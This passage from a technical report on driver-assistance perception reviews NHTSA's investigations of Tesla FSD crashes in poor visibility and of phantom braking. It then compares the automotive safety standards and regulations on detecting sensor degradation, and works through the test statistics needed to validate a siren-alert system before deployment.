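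### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened the case on 17 October 2024 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged drove into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One killed a pedestrian and another reportedly injured someone. The preliminary evaluation, the first stage of such a case, covered an estimated 2.4 million cars. NHTSA counts only conditions that a car's own equipment cannot overcome, so it excludes ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can deal with.

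NHTSA first described the problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. It had narrowed that description by the time it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defines the problem as a failure of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. No camera works well in thick fog, so the central issue is now whether the car can detect when its cameras are unreliable.

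The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, including the death and the injury already mentioned. NHTSA is also examining six more incidents that may be related. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until "immediately before the crash". The agency learned of further crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers. In each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

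The agency has not published the intervals in seconds. But given the takeover times described earlier, an alert just before impact would leave most drivers no time to do anything useful.

The nine crashes cannot show how often the system fails, because the file omits foggy drives on which it warned the driver in time. Crashes may also be under-reported, the agency believes, because Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes uniformly.

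### An update that might have affected three crashes

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Even if that is right, the update might not have prevented any of the three, since it could have affected a crash just by giving an alert a second earlier. Nine crashes are also too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample of similar crashes, the true share that the update might affect could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. NHTSA is concerned about the updated system as well as the original.

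NHTSA also reviewed statements from an April 2025 earnings call, in which Tesla said its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If this works, it removes one cause of degradation instead of warning about it. It would presumably help less with fog and dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

### What the regulator asked for

In its first set of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the agency asked how each alert conveys the system's confidence that it can perform the driving task. It also asked how much time had passed between the last visibility alert and each crash. The second set, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July 2026, has 24 numbered requests and is much more detailed. Several of them concern uncertainty directly:

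| Evidence requested | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Time from fog or glare coming into view to recognition, alert and disengagement | Whether drivers get enough warning |
| The confidence value that triggers each alert | How sure the system must be before it warns |
| Counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences | How often the software is wrong, and in which direction |
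| Number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training and test data | Whether Tesla prepared the software for these conditions |
| Detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | How much each condition shortens the cameras' range |
| Monthly mileage with FSD on | How common the crashes are per mile driven |

The error counts cover two pieces of software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". NHTSA could use the counts to work out what share of degraded scenes each one recognises and how often it raises an alarm in good visibility. It could not work out calibration from them, because that requires the confidence given to each scene, not just the number of scenes on either side of a cut-off.

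The agency also did not ask for a separate error count for each condition, and a combined count can hide a serious weakness in one of them. Suppose a test set has 900 images from dirty lenses and 100 images with glare. Software that recognised 95% of the dirty-lens images but only half of the glare images would still recognise 90.5% of the degraded images overall.

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA also asked for the reasons, and for any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene. A silent yellow message is easy to miss for someone watching the road, and in the experiment by Gerber and colleagues described earlier, coloured bars alone did not get people to look up from a video. There could still be a good reason for the change, because drivers would learn to ignore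 a chime if most of the alerts were needless.

The agency also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each implied more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video that said FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes such statements has less reason to act on a yellow message. NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

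### The position in December 2026

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one about confidence thresholds. Answers about error counts and the change to the alert were still due in August.

None of the answers appears to be public, and they may never be. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), a later response has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it.

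As of early December, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the case or sought a recall. The agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall, as Chakraborty (2026) reported, but the analysis can also end without action. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* gives 18 months as the typical limit, which would be September 2027. The defect is still only alleged, as NHTSA has said that the crash data "raise concerns" but not that the cars are defective.

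Like the blinded-camera check in the earlier siren example, the degradation detection system has to judge, while the car is moving, whether an empty view means an empty road. If NHTSA's concerns are justified, Tesla's software failed in the conditions it was built for. The public record does not show whether the software uses calibrated probabilities. NHTSA asked about a "confidence value", but that does not establish that Tesla calculates one, or that anyone has checked it against how often the cameras really were impaired. The case is therefore evidence that judging perception on the road is hard, but not evidence for or against any of the methods described earlier.

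### Braking for nothing

A car can also make the opposite error and react to a hazard that isn't there. On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into what drivers call phantom braking in the 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the document that opened the inquiry, cites 354 complaints, although the closing document gives 314 for the same date. By 4 May, NHTSA (2022) had received 758.

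The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars. It is dated 29 June 2026, and the agency announced the closure on 2 July. Drivers typically reported that the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in the lane. Many described sunny days with shadows across the road. The braking happened only with cruise control, Autopilot (an older Tesla driver-assistance system) or FSD engaged, and was separate from automatic emergency braking. Most drivers overrode it by pressing the accelerator.

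After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents in its own and Tesla's records, or one for every 27 cars. It identified no collisions and concluded that the slowdowns had not reduced the distance to the car behind enough to cause one. It closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard".

The hazard is low, but it still exists. If a car slows by 20 mph over three seconds and the car behind keeps its speed, the gap shrinks by about 13 metres during the braking and by another 9 metres every second after that. A driver who had left a two-second gap at 70 mph, about 63 metres, would have time to react, but a tailgater might not.

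New reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. A plausible reason is that Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to address the problem. But complaints are a poor measure of how often the problem occurs. They more than doubled between February and May 2022, as the updates came out, and NHTSA noted that they tended to coincide with publicity, such as the opening of the inquiry. Owners may also have got used to the behaviour and stopped reporting it. A fall this steep probably reflects better software too, though nobody outside Tesla can say how much better. The agency added that closing the case did not mean it had concluded that no defect exists.

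The closure also does not show that stopping for no reason is safe. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) reported two deadly crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, so it is unknown whether a false detection caused either one.

The two inquiries overlap in one of the July 2026 requests. NHTSA asked which updates since April 2023 were meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those updates had changed the rate of misses. The question is sensible because the easiest way to stop a car from braking for shadows is to require stronger evidence before it brakes, which also makes it brake for fewer real obstacles in glare. The trade-off need not apply to warnings, which can have a lower threshold than the brakes.

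### Would radar have helped?

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Automotive Dive notes that developers of such systems typically add radar and lidar to improve detection. Radar could plausibly have helped in some of the crashes, because its radio waves pass through fog and dust, and sunlight does not dazzle it. It also accurately measures the distance and speed of a vehicle ahead, and in several cases FSD lost track of that vehicle or never detected it. It is less certain that radar would have saved the pedestrian, because people reflect it weakly.

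Tesla argues against radar on the grounds that a second sensor adds its own errors. In messages published by the trade site Electrek, Musk wrote that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise". He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed at the time. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available, and adds that Tesla engineers reportedly warned Musk against dropping radar. The site openly criticizes Tesla's decision.

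*NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-written item from a Chinese motoring channel, attributes to Musk the view that contradictory sensor data confuse the system and are riskier than a single sensor. By contrast, it says, most large Chinese carmakers treat lidar as a backup for rare conditions in which cameras fail. Falling lidar prices have made that choice easier, and lidar now appears in cars costing around 100,000 yuan.

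Musk's argument holds for a car that combines its sensors badly. The simulation by Fadili and colleagues showed that adding a poor detector to a good one helps only when the weights reflect each detector's true error. A second sensor therefore helps only if the car can estimate fairly well which one to trust. This is difficult with ordinary radar, which can confuse a stopped car with a bridge or a sign.

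But a car with only cameras still has to judge whether they are reliable, and it has less to go on. If the cameras show an empty road while the radar shows a vehicle getting closer, the conflict is a sign that something is wrong. Removing the radar removes that sign without making the cameras any better. This seems to me the stronger argument in glare or fog, where the cameras fail but the radar mostly still works.

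The braking inquiry offers some evidence for each side. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with" the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. If radar had been the main source of false alarms, one would expect removing it to reduce them. But reports later fell to almost nothing even though Tesla did not return to radar, so better camera software may have been enough to fix that particular error.

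A microphone would probably have added little, because a car or a pedestrian in fog has no siren to detect, and Xu and Sankar's system for detecting engine and tyre noise worked poorly from a moving car.

Tesla may hold more direct evidence. The company gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek takes the title to mean that Tesla knew radar catches hazards that cameras miss. That may be right, but a title is weak evidence and the contents are not public. NHTSA has asked for the test records behind the document and for any validation in reduced visibility from before and after the 2021 change. Comparing the same kind of car in the same fog, with and without radar, would come closest to answering the question.

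## Which standards and laws apply, and what do they ask about uncertainty?

In Europe, an approval authority examines a new model before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies the car itself, and NHTSA investigates later if something seems wrong. In both places, engineers also follow technical standards, many of them from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). These are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but a company that ignored them would find it hard to argue after a crash that it had taken reasonable care. Consumer ratings have no legal force, but they influence which cars people buy.

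### Broken parts and working parts

Part 1 of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, limits the standard's scope to hazards caused by "malfunctioning behaviour" of safety-related electrical and electronic systems, for example when a microphone cable breaks. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. These ratings determine the hazard's integrity level, from A to D, or show that ordinary quality management is enough. At level D, the target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours.

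ISO 26262 has no comparable number for how often a working detector may be wrong. It calls for run-time checks for faults, but a check that the microphone is still producing a signal would pass even if wind were drowning out the siren. The current edition dates from 2018. Comments on a working draft of the next edition closed on 3 March 2026, and Omnex (2026), a consultancy, expects publication in the second quarter of 2028.

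The masked siren falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, the term NHTSA used in its July 2026 letter about emergency scenes. The standard applies to functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings, especially emergency interventions and automation Levels 1 to 5. It includes foreseeable misuse by drivers but excludes cybersecurity, so it does not cover the inaudible commands that Guan and colleagues wanted to block.

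ISO (2022) sorts driving scenarios into four areas, which form a grid. For a siren detector they might contain the following:

| | Known to the engineers | Unknown to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Wind masks the siren at motorway speed | A new model of siren that the detector misses and nobody has tested |
| Not hazardous | A loud siren on a quiet street | An untested siren that the detector happens to recognise |

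Engineers search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through road tests. They then improve the function or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable.

"Unknown" in this grid means unknown to the engineers, whereas epistemic uncertainty is the model's lack of knowledge. An American siren may be unfamiliar to an Italian detector, but it is a known scenario if the engineers have thought of it and restricted the function to Italy. A detector can give a confident output in a scenario that nobody has thought of, so logged uncertainty would reveal only some of the scenarios in the top right of the grid.

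Under ISO 21448, manufacturers are supposed to keep watching for new hazards after they sell a vehicle. They choose and justify their own targets for acceptable risk. ISO marked the standard for revision on 14 October 2025. The project for a second edition, ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, has only reached the registration stage.

### The specification for machine learning

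ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI, and mainly to machine learning. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. It addresses uncertainty more directly than the older standards, with a clause on deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty" and others on choosing metrics and thresholds, safety measures during operation and collecting data from the field. None of its clause headings mentions calibration. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists run-time monitoring of the AI's behaviour and performance as part of its lifecycle.

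According to its introduction, the specification does not set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because the uses of AI are too varied and the technology is changing too quickly. Each developer has to build a safety argument for its own system instead. This is reasonable, since a siren alert and an emergency brake need very different thresholds. But it also allows one company to check calibration in fog while another argues that its detector is safe without checking calibration at all.

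*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects instead that nobody has turned the acceptable risk for a whole vehicle with a Level 3 system into error rates for the AI component. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this has already been done. The same difficulty could arise with a siren alert. Before engineers can set a limit on missed sirens, someone has to decide how many blocked ambulances are tolerable, and how many of those the detector may cause when the driver is also supposed to be listening.

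ISO marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026 and plans to follow it with a series of full standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology. ISO registered both projects on 7 October 2026, so publication is probably years away. Later parts are to refine the requirements for particular methods such as machine learning, and anything about calibration would fit most naturally there. Work on a technical report with examples, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began in June 2026.

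### A stop-sign detector on paper

A worked example already exists. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applied the specification to a camera system that recognises traffic signs for an automated vehicle. The starting point is a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. From this and from assumptions about speed and braking, Hawkins derives three safety requirements:

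- The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must not report one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The first requirement is weaker than it looks, because a detector that found 19 signs in every frame and never found the twentieth would still score 95%. If that sign were half hidden by a branch, seeing it in more frames would not help much. Random misses are less serious. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, a car covers the last 80 metres in about 170 frames, and missing the sign in eight of them at random would do no harm. Hawkins does say that the number of frames needed for each sign has to be specified. That number matters more for safety than the overall percentage.

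The second requirement can be read in two ways, and someone checking the detector would need to know which was intended. It probably means that the detector must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of empty frames. An error in 1% of frames would still produce a false report about every three seconds, which is tolerable only if later software waits for several frames to agree. The requirement could also mean that the detector must not report a non-existent sign with more than 99% confidence, which would allow a false report at 98%.

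Hawkins then replaces the three requirements with one testable measure, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score depends on how the detections rank, not on calibration, so a detector would score the same with or without Platt scaling. But the scaling matters a great deal if the car's decision software uses the confidences, as it would when weighing the camera against a map.

The example covers conditions more thoroughly. The detector has to meet the 0.90 target across ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. With three or four levels of each, there are 1,728 combinations, though some are impossible. The example dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, which averages roughly 30 images per combination and less than one per class in each combination. Heavy rain was underrepresented, so the example adds synthetic images of it. In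 tests, the chosen model met the target up to a haze level of 0.5 on a scale of artificial disturbance.

A simple form of run-time monitoring uses software in front of the detector to reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that show a damaged camera. The vehicle can then switch to a safe state. Because this check uses the image instead of the detector's confidence, it could catch a blinded camera that results in no detections. None of the example requirements specifies how often the check must be right.

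### A standard for cars without drivers

UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, centres on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the latest edition, which added lorries. Developers must define indicators that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold once the vehicle is in use. An indicator could, for example, test the claim that a detector is calibrated in rain.

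However, the standard does not cover driver assistance. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) assumes that the vehicle operates "without human supervision", whereas a Level 2 car needs a driver to supervise it. A carmaker could use the method voluntarily, but it would have to add an argument about the driver. The studies of warnings and takeovers described earlier suggest that this argument would be the hardest part.

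### Approval before sale

The main binding rule for Level 2 cars outside the United States and China is UN Regulation 171, which came into force on 22 September 2024. It covers systems that assist with both steering and speed for sustained periods. Countries that apply it, including EU members, require approval before sale. *UN Regulation No 171* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2024) uses "shall" for things a system must always do, "shall aim to" for things that may not always be achievable, and "shall be designed to" for requirements that are hard to check well by testing. For this last group, the authority examines the system's design.

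Detecting the system's own limits, which the regulation calls system boundaries, falls under the second kind, because the car "shall aim to detect" them. A stricter rule applies to failures, including blocked and misaligned sensors, which an active system must be capable of detecting. Mud on a lens would therefore come under the stricter rule, while fog would come under the weaker one because the regulation lists it among the environmental conditions that may form a boundary. If a car does not do something it should aim to do, the manufacturer has to show the authority why, and how the car remains free from unreasonable risk.

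The manufacturer sets the boundaries. It must list the ones the car can detect, explain how the car detects them, and justify why failing to detect the others does not make the car unsafe. The authority must also examine situations in which a fault-free system creates a risk through "wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment", which is very close to ISO 21448's idea of a functional insufficiency. Following that voluntary standard therefore helps a manufacturer meet its legal obligations, because it produces much of the analysis the authority wants.

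One condition for starting assistance is that the system has not detected that it is outside its boundaries. A car that fails to recognise thick fog therefore meets this condition. The justification for undetectable boundaries is supposed to prevent this, but it covers only boundaries that the car can never detect, not those it usually detects but sometimes misses. To assess the boundaries it sometimes misses, the authority would need to know the miss rate, and the regulation does not set a limit for it.

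### How much notice must the driver get?

When the car detects that it has passed a boundary, it must notify the driver immediately and end its assistance in a controllable way. When it detects that it is approaching a boundary, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time", which the regulation does not define in seconds.

It is much more exact about the driver's attention. Above 10 km/h, the car must tell drivers to look at the road once they have looked away for five seconds. It must escalate that request within another three seconds, and tell them to take over within five more. The difference is understandable, since a car can time a glance, but no single figure would suit both fog that may thicken over ten minutes and low sun that may appear at the exit of a tunnel. Without any minimum warning time, though, an authority faced with alerts as late as those NHTSA describes in the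 Tesla case would have to argue about what "appropriate" means.

The messages must be unambiguous and timely. The regulation neither requires nor forbids the car to display its confidence, so a heartbeat display like the one Kunze and colleagues tested would be possible if it did not confuse the driver.

### Two successes in three runs

The manufacturer also declares what the system can do, for example the highest speed at which it avoids a stationary car. The system must succeed in at least 90% of the corresponding tests to be credited with that ability, and the manufacturer must document those tests. The authority conducts or witnesses its own tests, with at least two runs of each basic scenario. If one run fails, there is a third, and the system passes the scenario if two runs succeed.

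For a system that succeeds with probability p in each independent run, the chance of passing is:

p² + 2p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p)

The chance of passing is 97% at p = 0.9 and still 78% at p = 0.7, so the runs alone would let through most systems that fail three times in ten. They can expose a badly exaggerated declaration, but the 90% claim depends on the manufacturer's documents. The authority can ask for more runs, and it must also vary conditions such as the type of vehicle and its position in the lane. A 90% success rate on a test track doesn't show whether the detector is well calibrated, because nobody compares that rate with the confidence the detector reported.

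### Reports from the road

After approval, the manufacturer must notify the authority "as soon as practical" of any collision it learns of that caused an injury needing medical assistance, or set off an airbag or similar device, if the system had been on within the previous five seconds. It must then investigate whether the system was involved. At least once a year it also has to report, among other things:

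- the distance driven with the system active
- the number of such collisions
- how often the car switched assistance off because of a failure
- how often it did so because it had passed a boundary

The last count includes only the boundaries that the car detected. If the number falls from one year to the next, the weather may have been better, or the software may have become worse at recognising fog. An authority would need a sample of drives with independent labels to tell the difference, much like the counts of misses and false alarms that NHTSA has requested from Tesla. An authority could ask for this, because the regulation allows it to agree on additional information with the manufacturer. Most needless braking would not appear in the annual report, because it seldom injures anyone and does not necessarily switch the system off.

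The regulation is changing quickly. A first supplement to the original text took effect on 12 June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. There is also a newer version, the 01 series, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) was on the agenda of the UN's vehicle forum that November. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a further draft that would change the requirements for behaviour at system boundaries and for judging whether the driver is looking at the road. By March 2026, GlobalAutoRegs also listed draft amendments to an 02 series. Cars on sale at the same time may therefore have met different versions of the rules.

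### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI, including AI that acts as a safety component in certain products. The detailed requirements apply directly to most of these products, but not to cars, because vehicles already need type approval. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes new rules under the type-approval laws.

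This has limited bearing on calibration. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and their instructions to state the accuracy and how the provider measured it. It sets no figure for accuracy or robustness and does not mention calibration error as a required measure. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, to as late as August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A delay would have little direct effect on cars, which would face those requirements only through later vehicle rules.

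### Investigation after sale

US law has no equivalent of the approval under Regulation 171. Federal safety standards set performance tests, and each manufacturer certifies that its cars would pass them. No federal standard specifically covers Level 2 systems or siren detection, so a company can put either on the road without showing NHTSA any test results. The agency can demand documents, as it has in the Tesla investigation, and can ultimately order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the car meets every standard.

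In 2021 NHTSA also ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, and it amended the order in 2025. This window is six times as long as the UN one, so it is more likely to include a crash in which the system disengaged in fog and the driver spent several seconds trying to recover.

US investigators work with real failures, including combinations of conditions that no test track would have covered, but people have to be exposed to those failures first. European authorities see the manufacturer's argument earlier, but they depend on it for everything they have not tested themselves. Neither the US nor the European approach requires a manufacturer to publish how reliable its detector's confidence is.

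In the United States, NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking sets a numerical limit on braking in two false-alarm tests. The car drives over a steel plate in one and between two parked cars in the other, and the automatic brakes must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration in each. As issued, the rule applies from September 2029. The tests check only how the car behaves in two known situations, so a detector could pass both while reporting confidences that are far too high everywhere else.

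### China and Euro NCAP

In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for "combined driver assistance", its term for Level 2 systems. Unlike the ISO standards, it would be binding, with a proposed start date of January 2027 for newly approved models. The draft included tests on tracks and public roads, and requirements for driver monitoring, safety risk analysis and data recording. Its approach is closer to Regulation 171 than to the American system because manufacturers would have to pass before sale.

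Euro NCAP, which publishes crash-test ratings for car buyers, introduced a separate grading for motorway assistance in 2020. The grade depends on how much the car helps, how well it keeps the driver engaged, and what it does in an emergency or if the system fails. Strong assistance cannot make up for poor driver engagement, so a very capable system that encourages people to stop watching the road gets a mediocre grade. The Tesla Model 3 was rated only "Moderate" in the first round for this reason. The principle is relevant to uncertainty displays because some of them raise trust without improving attention. But Euro NCAP grades the car's behaviour and the information given to the driver, not the probabilities behind them.

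### One siren alert under all these rules

Suppose a carmaker wants to sell a function like Gabrielli and colleagues' prototype, which detects a siren with microphones and alerts the driver. A second version also makes a Level 2 car move aside for an ambulance.

| Rule | Alert only | Alert and moving aside |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (voluntary) | Yes, if the function is safety-related | Yes |
| ISO 21448 (voluntary) | Probably | Yes |
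| ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary) | Yes, if the learned detector has a safety requirement to meet | Yes |
| UL 4600 (voluntary) | No | No |
| UN Regulation 171 (law where adopted) | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act's detailed requirements | Not directly | Not directly |
| US defect law | Yes | Yes |
| China's draft standard | No | Yes |
| Euro NCAP assistance grading | No | As part of the whole system |

On its own, the alert falls outside Regulation 171 because it neither steers nor controls speed. The car still needs European type approval, but the approval authority would have little reason to examine the siren detector. Under ISO 26262, the carmaker might well conclude that ordinary quality management is enough, since a driver who gets no alert can still look in the mirror. ISO 21448 is the most useful of the voluntary standards because wind, music and unfamiliar sirens can cause errors even when the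 equipment is working properly.

Many more requirements apply if the system moves the car aside. Under Regulation 171, the car may leave its lane to form a corridor for emergency vehicles only where national traffic rules require and allow it. It must keep enough distance from other road users and return to its lane afterwards. For any manoeuvre out of the lane, it also needs sensors with sufficient range to the front, side and rear. A false siren detection could therefore make the car break the rule about leaving its lane, whereas the same error in the first version would only annoy the driver. The regulation does not require a car to be able to form a corridor, and it does not specify how a car that can do so should recognise an ambulance.

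### No figure for calibration and no test with a siren

None of these standards or laws appears to set a numerical limit on calibration error. The standards require developers to choose measures and justify them, and the laws set tests for the car's behaviour. A developer can satisfy both with a detector that is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, if the car behaves acceptably in the tests.

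A simple limit on calibration error would not necessarily be an improvement. The useless detector described earlier, which always gives a 1% chance of a siren, would pass a rule that required an expected calibration error below 5%. For object detectors, the regulator would also have to specify the confidence threshold, the required overlap and the weather. The more serious omission is that nobody has to report calibration, even for a function that uses confidence to decide when to warn the driver.

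The rules do not appear to include a test for sound-based detection either. Regulation 171 allows authorities to use soft dummy cars, pedestrians and bicycles in place of real ones, which suits cameras and radar. A foam car on a moving platform does not sound like a real one, so it could not be used to test a system like Xu and Sankar's, which detects engine and tyre noise. The regulation also permits real vehicles as targets, but none of the listed scenarios involves a siren. A carmaker could sell the alert-only version in Europe or the United States without any outside body checking whether it detects an ambulance at motorway speed with the radio on.

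## What evidence would be enough before deployment?

No standard sets a pass mark for a siren alert. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several firms, found that companies testing automated driving systems do not share one either, and that they base release decisions on a combination of requirements, measurements, benchmarks and engineering judgement. A safety case lets an outsider inspect that combination. In it, the company states its claim, breaks the claim into parts that engineers can test, and attaches evidence to each part.

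This section's example is a car that uses outside microphones and cameras to alert its driver to an approaching emergency vehicle. The numerical limits proposed below are illustrative unless a source is named.

### One claim and its five parts

The claim might be that, on Italian roads at up to 90 km/h, the system alerts drivers to an approaching emergency vehicle early enough for them to make way, and that its false alerts cause less harm than its correct alerts prevent.

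The conditions of use have to list the sirens, weather, road types and cabin noise that the claim covers. They also have to list separately the cases in which only one sensor can help. Microphones can't detect the silent emergency vehicles that Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues describe, and cameras can't detect vehicles that are out of sight. The company could leave silent vehicles out of the claim, but it would have to tell drivers that it had done so.

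*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes earlier work that wrote this kind of claim as a contract, under which a pedestrian detector must reach a required performance as long as its inputs meet stated assumptions. For a siren alert, one assumption might be that wind noise stays below a set level. The car would then have to measure wind noise while driving, and the safety case would need evidence that this measurement is reliable.

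| Part of the claim | Criterion | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Fewer than 1 miss in 1,000 approaches in each condition, and fewer than 1 false alert in 17 hours | ISO 21448 has an example of the test method; both limits are proposals |
| Calibration | Outputs near the alert threshold and near 95% are right as often as stated, to within one percentage point | Proposal |
| Low confidence | The system recognises a blocked camera or a drowned-out microphone in 99% of trials, and stops treating that sensor's silence as a sign of an empty road | UN Regulation 171 requires Level 2 systems to be able to detect blocked sensors; the rest is a proposal |
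| Driver behaviour | Drivers with the alert make way sooner than drivers without it, and do no worse when it fails | Proposal |
| After sale | The company tracks errors in use and withdraws the alert if they exceed the limits | ISO 21448 requires field monitoring; the withdrawal rule is a proposal |

The limit of one false alert in 17 hours comes from the earlier example, in which a siren occurs in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving. At that limit, about half of the alerts would be real.

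### Three thousand approaches in each condition

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent approaches is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

To show a miss rate below one in 1,000, the system has to detect about 3,000 approaches in a row. If engineers plan to allow one miss, they need about 4,740 approaches, or about 6,300 if they plan to allow two.

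The result also depends on the confidence level. ISO 21448 uses the same formula to work out how far a car with automatic braking must drive without braking unnecessarily. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, note that the standard uses 67% confidence in its example but requires no particular level. The siren alert would need about 1,100 approaches at 67% confidence and 4,600 at 99%. A company that reports "no misses" should therefore give both the number of trials and the confidence level.

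A good system can easily fail such a test. One that misses one approach in 2,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 without a miss. Even at one miss in 10,000, the chance is 74%. Betschinske and colleagues warn that extending a test after a miss makes it easier for a bad system to pass. If engineers carried on and applied the 4,740 rule instead, a system that misses exactly one in 1,000 would pass 7.6% of the time rather than 5%. They can avoid this by choosing a sequential test in advance, which is designed to be checked as the data come in.

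Existing tests are far too small to show that a detector is ready for deployment. John and Dabaja tested AVNet on 205 clips of emergency vehicles. Even if it had recognised all of them, its true miss rate could still have been as high as 1.5%, or almost 5% for the 61 ambulances alone. With no misses on the 400 pairs in the Guan study, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 0.75%.

Calibration needs similar numbers. If outputs given 95% confidence really are right 95% of the time, measuring this to within one percentage point takes:

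n = 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825

The formula gives the same answer for outputs of 5%, which matter more here because they are close to the 4.8% alert threshold worked out earlier. Widening the margin to three percentage points cuts the required sample size to about 200, but the check could then barely distinguish 5% from 8%.

False alerts are much easier to count because the test doesn't need an ambulance. Fifty hours of varied driving without a false alert would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 17 hours. If there were five false alerts, showing the same limit would take about 175 hours.

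### Why thousands of frames may be only ten trials

A ten-second approach filmed at 30 frames per second gives 300 frames, so ten approaches give 3,000. They do not give 3,000 trials, because if mud covers the lens, it spoils all 300 frames of an approach together. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of frames, m the number per approach and ρ the correlation between frames of the same approach. With ρ = 0.9, the 3,000 frames are worth about 11 independent trials. Ten approaches without a miss show only that the miss rate is below about 26%.

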